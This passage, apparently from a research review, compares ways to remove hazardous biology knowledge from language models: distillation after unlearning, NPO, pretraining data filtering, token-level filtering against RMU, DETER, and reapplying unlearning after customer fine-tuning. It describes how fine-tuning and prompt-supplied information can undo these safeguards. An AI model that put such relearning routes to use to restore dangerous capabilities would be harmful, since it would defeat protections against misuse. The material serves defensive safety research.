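The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, distillation made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn in every setting, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. This is plausible, but nobody has shown the full benefit of distillation on a model of useful size.

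*NPO as the first step.* Lee and colleagues didn't distil an NPO model, and there is reason to doubt that distillation would work well if the model had been trained on harmful answers from a fine-tuned copy. After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1 still gave useful answers to 97% of the harmless questions that drew on the same knowledge. A student would probably learn the teacher's refusals and not learn anything the teacher had completely stopped showing, but it would still learn, through ordinary text, the facts that NPO suppresses only in harmful answers.

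An unlearned teacher in effect sorts text into harmful and harmless, and gives useless predictions on the harmful part. A developer might get the same result by sorting the text with a classifier, leaving out the harmful part, and training a new model on the rest. Lee and colleagues argue that filtering requires labelling the whole pretraining corpus, which they consider impractical, while their method needs labels for only 0.01% of it.

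That reply is less convincing now, because a classifier trained on a small labelled sample can label everything else with little compute. Distilling from a teacher after unlearning does have another advantage over filtering the student's training text. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, which can reveal facts that the text doesn't contain. For example, a harmless sentence might name one laboratory that stores a virus, while the teacher also gives a high probability to a second laboratory that the developer doesn't want the student to learn about. Applying unlearning to the teacher first could prevent this leak.

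A developer can unlearn and distil an existing model, whereas filtering has to happen before pretraining. Developers often distil large models anyway to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little to the cost.

### Models that never saw the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They kept hazardous biology out of the training data for some of the models, which gave them a comparison that most unlearning studies lack.

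The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues works in two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a technical list. More than 90% of documents don't, and these are kept without further checks. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and removes those that look hazardous. Running the classifier took under 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining set. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

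The filtered models showed substantial resistance to as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. In Fan and colleagues' test, sixty passages were enough to undo NPO. Even if each passage had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 120,000, or 1/2,500 of the 300 million used on the filtered models. The models and measures of success differ, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap that large is hard to explain if NPO had removed much of the knowledge.

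More recent work compares filtering with RMU under matched conditions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens as well as whole documents, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest models, an attacker needed this many times more training tokens to restore the dangerous ability than after RMU:

| Kind of filtering | Training needed, relative to RMU |
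|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Leaving hazardous tokens out of the loss | 3 times |
| Removing hazardous tokens | 13 times |

The advantage over RMU grew with model size. The figure for whole documents is far below the gap in *Deep Ignorance*, so how much filtering helps must depend heavily on the filter, the model and the attack. Neither study included NPO in its main comparison, but in Tian and Zhou's table NPO was no harder to reverse than RMU.

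*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression of the hazardous subject during pretraining. At every model size, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with either filtering alone or RMU. The result complicates the use of relearning speed as evidence of how much knowledge a model has lost. A model trained on filtered data is already the standard for not having the knowledge, so if another model relearns the subject even more slowly, the reason can't be that it knows less. Suppression during pretraining must have made the subject harder to learn.

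O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, such as through a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with hazardous information in the prompt. Filtering also works much better for facts than for a model's readiness to write harmful answers, which doesn't come from any particular set of documents.

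O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can apply NPO to the unfiltered model and run the relearning test on it, with the filtered model as the control.

### When the developer keeps the weights

Much of this matters less for a model that nobody outside the company can retrain. Models that customers can fine-tune through a company's service fall between these and open-weight models, because customers supply the data but never receive the weights.

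*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) suggests a remedy for that case that takes little computation. None of the methods it tested, including its own, K-FADE, held up after 200 steps of fine-tuning with eight examples per step. K-FADE held up best against training on Wikipedia text, but still failed after training on documents related to the forgotten subject. The researchers then added the weight change from unlearning again after fine-tuning, which restored part of the forgetting, most of all with K-FADE. A company could do the same each time a customer fine-tunes its model, although the customer might lose some of the new training, and the remedy is useless once the weights are public.
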